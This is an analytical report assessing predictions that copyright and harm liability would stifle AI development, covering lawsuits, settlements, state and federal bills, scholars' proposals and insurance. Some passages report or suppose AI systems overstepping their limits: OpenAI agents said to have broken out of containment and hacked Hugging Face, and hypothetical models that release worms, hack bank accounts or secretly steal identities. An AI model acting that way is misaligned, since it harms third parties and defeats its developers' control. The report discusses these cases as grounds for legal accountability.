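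### Anthropic before and after the settlement

The trade groups were wrong about how investors would react. By the end of July 2025, with the class certified and a trial less than five months away, investors were negotiating to buy shares in Anthropic at a valuation of about $170 billion. On September 2 the company announced it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. It had disclosed the settlement a week earlier, but the amount did not become public until September 5. In February 2026 it raised another $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

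These two rounds totaled $43 billion. TechNet's brief had put venture investment in all American generative AI companies from 2019 to 2024 at $53.6 billion. One defendant raised about four-fifths of that amount in six months, after the order that was predicted to drive investors away.

Anthropic could afford the settlement because it was growing quickly. Its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. The settlement was less than 1 percent of its September valuation, and the company could pay in installments over about two years.

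Anthropic also kept releasing models. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August, followed after the settlement by Sonnet 4.5 in September, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the next February. The first of these later models were already in development when the company settled, so their release dates are weak evidence of the settlement's effect. But the terms required Anthropic only to destroy its pirated files and pay for its past conduct, not to withdraw any model.

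Investors might have put in even more without the lawsuit. Alsup's ruling that training itself was fair use may also have reassured them, because it meant Anthropic was paying for a past mistake it could avoid repeating. Investors would have found it much harder to dismiss the cost as a one-time expense if he had ruled that every future model needed a license for every book.

### Licensing deals

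a16z argued in 2023 that developers could not license enough material to train a model. They have licensed a growing amount since then. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, listed examples in an October 2026 court brief. The Associated Press made a deal with OpenAI in July 2023, and the German publisher Axel Springer followed that December. Amazon licensed material from The New York Times in May 2025. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Universal Music made agreements with Stability AI and Nvidia, Warner Music made one with Stability AI, and the image library Getty made one with the AI search company Perplexity.

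Some of the reported licensing fees are substantial. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was worth about $250 million over five years, and Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 to use a book for three years, with the money split between author and publisher.

These deals don't refute a16z, which had already called such agreements irrelevant because they cover only a small part of what a model needs. At HarperCollins's price, licensing seven million books for three years would cost $35 billion, before counting any websites. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, also argues that licensing at internet scale is impossible. He adds that the deals don't prove a general market for training rights exists, because a company may sign a license to get access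 to material or to avoid a lawsuit. Many news agreements also let a chatbot quote or summarize current articles, which is different from training.

The deals show that developers can pay for some of their most valuable material and keep working. Fear of liability may have encouraged them to pay, although publishers are still suing. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of lawsuits and deals, and its November update included a new suit by Canadian publishers against Anthropic.

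Alsup's ruling also suggests that developers could obtain books more cheaply by buying and scanning print copies. If secondhand copies averaged $10, the 482,000 books in the settlement would cost less than $5 million, plus scanning costs. But other judges don't have to follow Alsup, and this method wouldn't work for material that nobody sells in print.

### The company that closed

The best evidence for the warnings comes from Ross Intelligence, a startup that built an AI search engine for lawyers. Ross wanted to train it on material from Westlaw, a legal database, but Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused to grant a license. Ross then used a contractor, LegalEase, to obtain training material that drew on Westlaw's headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of the legal points in each court opinion.

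Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Ross shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross had also said it could not raise another round of funding while the suit continued. Investors later backed Anthropic during a far larger case, but Anthropic was a very different company.

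Ross had been closed for about four years when it first lost in court. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held that it had copied at least 2,243 copyrighted headnotes, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, and that the copying was not fair use. He had previously thought a jury should decide the matter. The Third Circuit upheld his ruling on September 29, 2026, in the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training.

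The appeals court held that Westlaw's headnotes are copyrightable and that Ross could not copy them to build a competing legal research tool. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, the judges saw nothing exceptional in the dispute. Ross's tool found existing court opinions that matched a user's question and did not write anything itself, and the judges emphasized that the case did not involve generative AI.

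Lawyers nevertheless expect other courts to consider the reasoning soon, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the reasoning should worry developers of generative models. Those developers can reply that a chatbot is a less direct substitute for a novel than one legal search engine is for another. But a news publisher could argue much as Thomson Reuters did against an AI service that answers questions from the publisher's articles.

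Ross is good evidence that a copyright suit can destroy a small AI company long before a judgment, but it is poor evidence about the industry, because other companies went on building AI tools for lawyers. They included Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023 for $650 million, and Harvey, which investors valued at $8 billion in December 2025. Harvey made an agreement to use legal content from LexisNexis, Westlaw's rival. As with online music after Napster, at least some of the companies that succeeded got permission to use the content they needed.

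### Has anyone tested the 2023 prediction?

a16z warned about both "actual" and "potential" liability, and only the second has clearly arrived. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft two months after a16z made its prediction, and dozens of others have sued since. If the mere possibility of liability could kill AI development, it has had three years to do so. a16z itself led a funding round for the French developer Mistral in December 2023. The claim that potential liability would "significantly hamper" development is too vague to score, because a16z did not say how much slower progress would have to be.

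Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. He ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. But he thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model might flood the market with competing books even if it never copied a sentence. This theory is known as market dilution. Alsup had rejected it, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write creates more competition for authors.

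Chhabria also rejected the industry's warnings, calling it "ridiculous" to suggest that losing copyright cases would stop the technology. He wrote that if developers needed the works as badly as they claimed, they would find a way to pay. This prediction is also untested. Unlike a16z, Chhabria had no financial interest in his prediction, but a judge has no special ability to forecast what a license would cost.

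#### The OpenAI cases

A bigger decision may come soon from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling about a dozen cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the Times and the Authors Guild. The parties asked him in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The US government is among those supporting OpenAI's view of fair use.

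PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the court its expert had found only 24 word-for-word reproductions of the publishers' articles in 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats. This finding would help OpenAI show that people don't use ChatGPT to read the original articles for free. It would help less against an argument about market dilution, which doesn't require the model to reproduce anything.

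The news publishers are claiming damages for 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If each work counted separately, statutory damages could range from $8.1 billion at the ordinary minimum to $1.62 trillion for willful infringement. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in February 2026, so it could survive the first figure but not the second. The number of works may shrink, as it did for Anthropic. Copyright law counts a compilation as one work for statutory damages, so a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work.

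Besides damages, the Times asked the court to order the destruction of any models that incorporate its articles, much as the film studios once asked a judge to have every Betamax disabled. Such an order could harm OpenAI more than a large damages award, because the company would have to train replacement models without the disputed material. Courts have discretion over whether to grant these orders and might prefer to make OpenAI pay for continued use.

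#### European rulings

European courts have reached different results, partly because European law has no general equivalent of fair use. EU law instead permits "text and data mining", the automated analysis of works that a company can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved that right. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court relied on this kind of exception when it ruled for LAION, a nonprofit that had copied a photographer's picture while building a dataset for training AI.

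A month earlier, OpenAI lost a case in Munich brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court held that the model had memorized the lyrics, that this amounted to storing copies of them, and that the data mining exception did not cover it. The court found OpenAI liable for damages and ordered the company to stop. The judgment was open to appeal.

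This case is the closest thing to a test of actual liability for a generative model. ChatGPT stayed available in Germany, which is slight evidence against a16z's prediction. But the case concerned only nine songs, which a company can block without changing how it trains its models.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, holding that the model did not contain copies of Getty's pictures. Getty won only on a narrow point about its trademarks. The British case did not test the effect of liability for training either.

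### Can small companies survive what large ones can?

Both a16z and TechNet argued that only the biggest companies could bear the cost of liability. Statutory damages make this plausible, because they don't depend on a company's size. A startup that had downloaded the same 482,000 books as Anthropic would owe about $362 million at the ordinary minimum. Few startups could pay that, and their investors might reasonably prefer to close the company, as happened with Ross, rather than spend their money on lawyers.

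Small companies have not all suffered equally, though. The major record companies sued two startups that generate songs, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and stopped letting users download the music they made, which made the service much less useful. Suno raised $250 million the next month, at a valuation of $2.45 billion, while it was still fighting the labels in court. A fast-growing startup can evidently raise money despite a serious copyright suit, but a less successful one may have to accept whatever settlement terms it is offered.

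Most AI startups also differ from Ross because they pay to use a large model from a company like OpenAI or Google instead of training one. Several of these suppliers have promised, subject to conditions, to cover their business customers' legal costs if someone sues over the model's output. The plastics suppliers that abandoned implant makers gave up only a tiny part of their sales, but an AI developer that refused to sell access to its models would have little business left.

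This protects startups that build on other companies' models, but not those that want to compete with the suppliers. Copyright liability could make it harder for new developers to enter even while the industry as a whole grows quickly. Computing costs already keep most of them out, so researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of liability by counting companies. They would learn more by comparing startups that train their own models with startups that license them, before and after a major ruling.

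In the table, Anthropic's case counts as a test of how the class order affected investment, because the order led to a very large payment and no court reversed it. The case doesn't test the effect of a verdict.

| Prediction | Firms | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| a16z: potential copyright liability would kill AI development | None made | Tested and wrong |
| a16z: actual liability for training would kill or significantly hamper AI development | None made | Untested: US courts have not settled whether training is fair use, and the Munich ruling was narrow |
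| a16z: startups would be shut out if training infringed copyright | Untested for generative AI, though Ross closed during its lawsuit | None made |
| TechNet: the class action would probably force a settlement before an appeals court reviewed the legal questions | Tested and borne out for Anthropic | None made |
| TechNet: the class action threatened ruinous liability | Untested: Anthropic settled before trial | Untested, for the same reason |
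| TechNet: investors would avoid AI companies if the class order stood | Tested and wrong for Anthropic | Wrong so far for the largest developers; unclear for small ones |
| NetChoice: a class action could freeze innovation while the law was unsettled | None made | Tested and wrong |
| Chhabria: losing copyright cases would not stop the technology | None made | Untested: no broad ruling against training has come |

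## What is predicted about liability for harm done by frontier AI?

Besides suing AI developers over copyright, people can sue over harm a model does, such as injuring a user or breaking into a company's computers. Since 2024, companies and scholars have made many predictions about liability for harm done by frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most predictions remain untested, partly because several of the laws that prompted them failed or did not impose liability.

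### The liability developers already face

Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI developers, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They give three examples of harm for which a careless developer could plausibly be liable:

- Researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines.
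- A user asks a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without reasonable safeguards.

The developer's liability is least certain when a criminal misuses the model. Courts disagree about when a company must pay for a stranger's crime, as they have in lawsuits against gun makers.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Product liability generally covers products that a company has put on the market, so it might not apply to a model that escapes during testing, but negligence law could. European lawmakers are still arguing over the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports a growing debate there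 about who is responsible for harm that occurs before a system goes on sale.

#### The chatbot suits

The first large group of injury suits concerns chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go forward. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had helped build the technology.

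In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Character Technologies had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Snap also removed its speed filter without a judgment against it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and they claim both strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he misused the service. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on one day that November. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Because Adams was a bystander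 who had no contract with OpenAI, her case is closer than the others to the main worry about frontier AI, which is harm to people who never chose to use it.

California has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It is much narrower than strict liability, because a company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that its system didn't cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen it.

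### Liability, reporting duties and licensing

People who warn about AI laws often treat very different rules as the same. A liability rule determines who pays after someone is hurt. A reporting duty requires a developer to disclose its safety plans or accidents, and a licensing rule requires it to get permission before releasing a model. A developer could cope easily with one of these rules and be ruined by another.

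| Law or bill | Status | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Liability: removes one defense |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety duties, with lawsuits by the state |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Reporting |
| CLAIM Act, in Congress | Draft | Liability: makes it easier for third parties to sue |
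| SAFE AI Act, in Congress | Discussion draft | Government testing, safety standards and liability |
| MONITOR Act, in Congress | Proposed | Licensing |
| FRONTIER Act, in Congress | Proposed | Outside evaluation, without binding federal standards |

#### What people said about SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test their models, pay for annual audits, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

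Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Eight of the state's members of Congress warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted damage to open-source development and university research. She had co-founded an AI startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that had warned about copyright liability.

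The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving the state would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any developer doing business in California. Anthropic, which the bill might also have covered, said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the predictions were never tested. Even if it had become law, it would have been an imperfect test of liability, because ordinary negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care.

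#### What a year of SB 53 shows

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) describes it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. They must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up liability provisions to get the bill passed.

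SB 53, a reporting law, has not driven the leading AI developers out of California so far. After eleven months under the law, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in the state and have kept releasing models there. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the law's second month. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that AI has made striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year since SB 53 passed.

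But this is poor evidence about liability. SB 53 created no new right for injured people to sue, and it requires fairly little of developers. Pho reports that, according to California officials, even the Hugging Face hack fell below its reporting threshold. Moving to another state would not have exempted a company that still sold its models in California. The law's survival also doesn't show that Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz was wrong to warn that it could squeeze out startups, though any such effect would have to be indirect, because the strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

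#### New York and Congress

When New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, some critics predicted that developers would keep their most advanced models out of the state. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, replied that developers would have no economic reason to do so. From January 2027, anyone will be able to test the prediction by checking whether New Yorkers can use the same models as other Americans.

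But New York weakened the bill before it became law. The original version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law is much closer to California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If developers stay in New York, that won't show whether they would have stayed under the stricter bill.

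The federal proposals differ more. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

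The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this "an ambitious liability regime" in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They think the bill's biggest problem is delay, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. In November the bill's three sponsors promoted its safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, but their announcement didn't mention liability (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

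If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and AI companies then struggled, researchers would find it hard to tell whether liability was the cause, because the act would also let the government block a model's release or limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew. Don Beyer, one of the act's sponsors, predicts "an age of responsible AI innovation", which is as hard to measure as the chilling effect that opponents of such laws usually predict.

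### The case against more liability

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, argued in detail against strict liability in two essays in early 2025. In the first, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he argues that the United States has already tried the idea. Judges and scholars in the mid-twentieth century expected strict liability to start a "race to the top" in product safety, with insurers helping companies bear the cost. Supporters of AI liability now make the same argument. Ball thinks strict liability made insurance scarce, reduced the number of vaccine makers and made companies more cautious, while most injured people still got nothing.

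One of Ball's main concerns is that juries must decide what caused an injury even when experts disagree. He cites the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper with cancer, which appeals reduced to $21 million. About 154,000 other claims followed, and Bayer, which owns Roundup, has paid more than $10 billion. Ball says there is almost no evidence that such exposure causes cancer, but the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified the active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015, so the jury's decision was less strange than he suggests. Here too, liability changed part of a product line without ending the business. Bayer began replacing the ingredient in its American home and garden products in 2023 but went on selling it to farmers.

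Ball also argues that lawyers sue the richest company with a plausible connection to the injury. In AI, that would often be the model's developer, even if a customer had used the model recklessly. Because judges can expand liability without new legislation, one adverse ruling could spread from state to state. In his second essay, also in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he predicts that lawsuits will multiply if courts begin to hold AI developers liable.

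He therefore suggests changing the current system so that a developer could receive a safe harbor by accepting a regulator's oversight or following recognized best practices. California has since adopted a weaker protection. Under SB 813, a voluntary audit is relevant to a company's liability but doesn't settle it, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

Ball's more unusual idea is to let AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. A hospital might get less generous terms than a florist. Developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims. This could work well between a developer and its customers, but as a reader objected in a comment on the essay, it would work less well for bystanders because they never agree to any terms. Ball says the contracts could provide for compensating bystanders, but the two companies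 writing a contract would have little reason to make that compensation generous.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about small companies. He predicts that if Congress doesn't extend Section 230 to AI, uncertainty will "haunt developers and investors", and that small and open-source developers "could be decimated" as frivolous claims accumulate (R Street's *Google’s AI answers could come back to bite it*). Open-source developers are in an especially difficult position because they may earn nothing from a model and can't withdraw it or monitor its use once people have downloaded it.

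Congress hasn't extended Section 230 to AI, so part of Thierer's condition has been met. But the major chatbot suits have targeted OpenAI, Google and a well-funded startup. Lawyers who work for a share of the award have little reason to sue a developer with no money. That protects small developers from some lawsuits but not all. Ross Intelligence, the legal search startup, closed because of legal costs years before it lost its case.

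### The case for making developers pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that liability is useful because people disagree so much about how dangerous AI is. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that legislators must agree about a risk before they can write sensible safety rules, whereas a court only has to deal with harm that has occurred. A developer will pay little if its model is safe and more if it is dangerous.

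Weil also thinks courts consider too few of a defendant's choices in negligence cases. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer used standard safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider both questions, because it would pay for the harm even if it had used those techniques.

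Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close one gap in negligence law. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped the theft. The bill would make the developer liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct. The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act draft seems to rest on a similar idea.

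Weil responds to the objection that this would stifle innovation by arguing that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm they cause. No American state has tested this prediction by imposing strict liability on frontier developers. It also depends on the developer earning most of the value it creates. Suppose releasing a model would bring society $3 billion in benefits and cause $1 billion in harm, but the developer would earn only $800 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $200 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it, and society would lose a net benefit of $2 billion.

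Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence partly for this reason. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that negligence takes better account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. He would strengthen negligence in two ways. Developers would sometimes owe damages for purely financial or emotional harm, if a model had behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong. If a model acted like a thief or a hacker, a jury could hear the case without further proof that the developer had been careless. In the identity theft example, the victims would get a trial, but the developer could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

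#### The limits Ramakrishnan sees

Ramakrishnan also criticizes tort law, mainly because he worries that fear of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating their own models. A record of known dangers could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Governments rely heavily on developers to discover these dangers, so he calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He proposes regulation that lets officials or independent experts check whether developers are investigating risks properly.

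If he is right, reporting duties and liability work better together than either does alone. A developer that must test its models and publish the results can't protect itself by choosing not to test. Researchers could check his prediction by comparing how much safety testing developers publish before and after a large verdict, especially where the law doesn't require disclosure.

He, van der Merwe and Anderljung had earlier identified a problem that also weakens Weil's argument about disagreement. Developers respond to the damages they expect to pay, so the most overconfident company will be the least deterred. Under the same law, a cautious developer might hold back a model that a reckless rival releases. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that victims may never learn that an AI system was involved in their loss, that cases can take years, and that harm to elections or public debate rarely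 produces an injury anyone can sue over.

### When the harm is larger than the developer

The most serious weakness of liability arises only in catastrophes, when losses exceed what a company can pay. Damages give the company no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer has $500 billion in assets. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is $500 million. If a $2 billion precaution would remove the danger, society should want the developer to take it, but the developer would expect to save money by doing nothing. The worst disasters might also leave no court to award damages and nobody to sue.

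Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it changes when a company must pay but not how much it can pay. Ball, who disagrees with Weil about much else, also thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent catastrophes. He says managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

In a longer article, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil argues that when a developer causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. In the example above, the developer would ignore $9.5 billion of the expected harm. If the same flaw also had a 10 percent chance of causing a minor accident first, a court could award $95 billion in punitive damages for the minor accident, an amount the developer could afford. Ten percent of $95 billion is $9.5 billion, so the developer would have a reason to pay for the precaution.

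The arithmetic is correct, but a court would struggle to apply it. Someone would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and if the estimate were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall to $9.5 billion. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. If the minor accident did $50 million in damage, a limit of nine times that amount would allow only $450 million in punitive damages. The method also fails if no minor accident comes before the catastrophe.

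The Hugging Face hack shows what a warning accident might look like. If the company sued and won, ordinary damages would cover its own losses. Under Weil's approach, a court would also consider what the escape revealed about the chance of a much worse one.

### What insurers are doing

Insurers could pay victims when a developer can't, and could charge careless developers more. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require developers to buy cover for more than the developers themselves are worth. But insurers usually limit how much they will pay out, and they may be unable to price a risk with no history.

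Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked state regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude various AI claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, said insurers could handle a large loss at one company but not a single AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

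Other insurers see a new market. Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform badly since 2018, and the startup Armilla began offering AI liability policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These products mainly suit businesses with limited, measurable risks, such as wrong answers from a customer service chatbot.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers own and fund a mutual insurer. Because they would pay for one another's accidents, they would have a reason to enforce safety standards and review incidents together. Dattani co-founded a company that insures AI agents, so he has a business interest in the idea. The members would have too little money to cover a true catastrophe. If five developers each contributed $10 billion, the fund could pay 0.5% of a $10 trillion loss, so the insurer would be useful mainly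 for making competitors inspect each other.

The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these sources provide about $16 billion. But the law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount, so nuclear power doesn't show that an industry can survive unlimited liability for catastrophes.

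The insurance exclusions could affect small companies before any court rules against them. A hospital or bank may refuse to buy from a startup that can't get insurance, much as suppliers refused to sell to small implant makers. Researchers could check for this by counting the AI startups that lose insurance, and those that lose customers because they don't have it.

The table leaves out vague claims that a law would slow innovation.

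| Prediction | Result so far | When a test is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon, of OpenAI: SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California | Untested: the governor vetoed it | Only if a similar law passes |
| Eight members of Congress: developers might leave California or withhold models under SB 1047 | Untested: the governor vetoed it. The largest developers have stayed under SB 53, a weaker law | Only if a similar law passes |
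| Critics of the RAISE Act: developers would withhold their best models from New York | Untested: the law is not yet in force, and legislators weakened it | From January 2027, for the weaker version |
| Thierer: claims could decimate small and open-source developers without Section 230 protection | Untested: the major injury suits have targeted larger companies | When plaintiffs sue many small developers |
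| Ball: lawsuits will proliferate if courts hold AI developers liable | Untested: the Garcia case settled before trial | In the two or three years after a major verdict that survives appeal |
| Weil: companies will still invest heavily if they must pay for the harm AI causes | Untested: no state has imposed strict liability on frontier developers | After a law like Rhode Island's SB 358 or the SAFE AI Act takes effect |
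| Ramakrishnan: fear of liability will discourage developers from investigating risks | Untested: nobody has compared developers' testing before and after a large verdict | After the first large verdict against a frontier developer |

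## How much weight should the next such prediction get?

Nearly every prediction about liability for AI harm is still untested, so the best guide to the next one is how older warnings turned out. The table combines warnings that liability, or a similar legal burden, would ruin, close, drive away or hold back the companies that faced it, including two phrased as promises that less liability would bring more products. It leaves out the film studios' and authors' warnings about other people's technology, predictions that liability would do little harm, and predictions of only more lawsuits, higher costs or a settlement.

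| Prediction | Condition met? | Result for the firm or product | Result for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capitalists: Grokster's defeat would devastate legitimate new products | Yes, on a narrow ground | None made | Tested and wrong |
| Baker: the Grokster ruling would hammer the technology industry | Yes, on a narrow ground | None made | Tested and wrong |
| Cuban: after Grokster, only big corporations could afford to innovate | Yes, on a narrow ground | None made | Tested and wrong |
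| Frederick: the Aereo case threatened cloud computing | Yes, on a narrow ground | None made | Tested and wrong |
| Diller: Aereo would be finished if it lost | Yes | Tested and borne out | None made |
| Device makers: caps on damages would encourage innovation | Yes | None made | Tested and wrong on average |
| Citron: device innovation would decline without protection for suppliers | Yes | Tested and borne out for implants | None made |
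| Google: its Spanish news service could not continue | Yes | Tested and borne out, by Google's choice | None made |
| Opponents of FOSTA: sites would close services | Yes | Tested and borne out for some | None made |
| a16z: potential copyright liability would kill AI development | Yes | None made | Tested and wrong |
| TechNet: investors would avoid AI companies | Yes | Tested and wrong for Anthropic | Wrong so far for the largest developers |
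| NetChoice: a class action could freeze AI innovation | Yes | None made | Tested and wrong |
| Y2K lawsuits, implant materials, childhood vaccines, light aircraft (4 warnings) | Partly, until Congress acted | Legislative rescue | Legislative rescue |
| Video recorders, file sharing and internet access (3) | No | Untested | Untested |
| Search, linking, hosting, recommendations and remote storage (7) | No | Untested | Untested |
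| Defective software (3) | No | Untested | Untested |
| AI: actual copyright liability (3) | No | Untested | Untested |
| AI: harm and safety laws (4) | No | Untested | Untested |

Of these 36 warnings, four came true, eight were wrong, four ended in a legislative rescue and 20 are untested. Eleven percent of all 36 came true, but that counts every untested warning as wrong. Without the untested and rescued warnings, the share is four of 12, or 33 percent. Including the rescued warnings would raise it to 50 percent if all four were right and lower it to 25 percent if all four were wrong.

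No industry died in any of the 12 tested cases. The eight wrong warnings were all about a whole industry, while the four that came true were about one company, particular services or one category of product.

### How much can 12 cases prove?

If liability kills an industry with probability p, the chance that all n industries survive in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest death rate consistent with a record of no deaths, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 12 cases, that rate is about 22 percent.

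But the 12 cases aren't independent. Three are about Grokster, three about AI copyright suits and two about Aereo, which leaves seven separate episodes and raises the limit to about 35 percent. Several of the seven were also mild tests. Grokster and Aereo lost on grounds that a careful company could avoid, and no US court has made developers of generative AI pay for training itself, so a harsher ruling could be more dangerous than any in the table.

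### Warnings and products that nobody remembers

People have repeated Valenti's line about the Boston strangler for more than forty years, but few outside the device industry have heard of Citron, who was right about implants. Some collections include only failed predictions. The Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site, publishes industry warnings about regulation that it considers false alarms, so it can't show how often such warnings are right.

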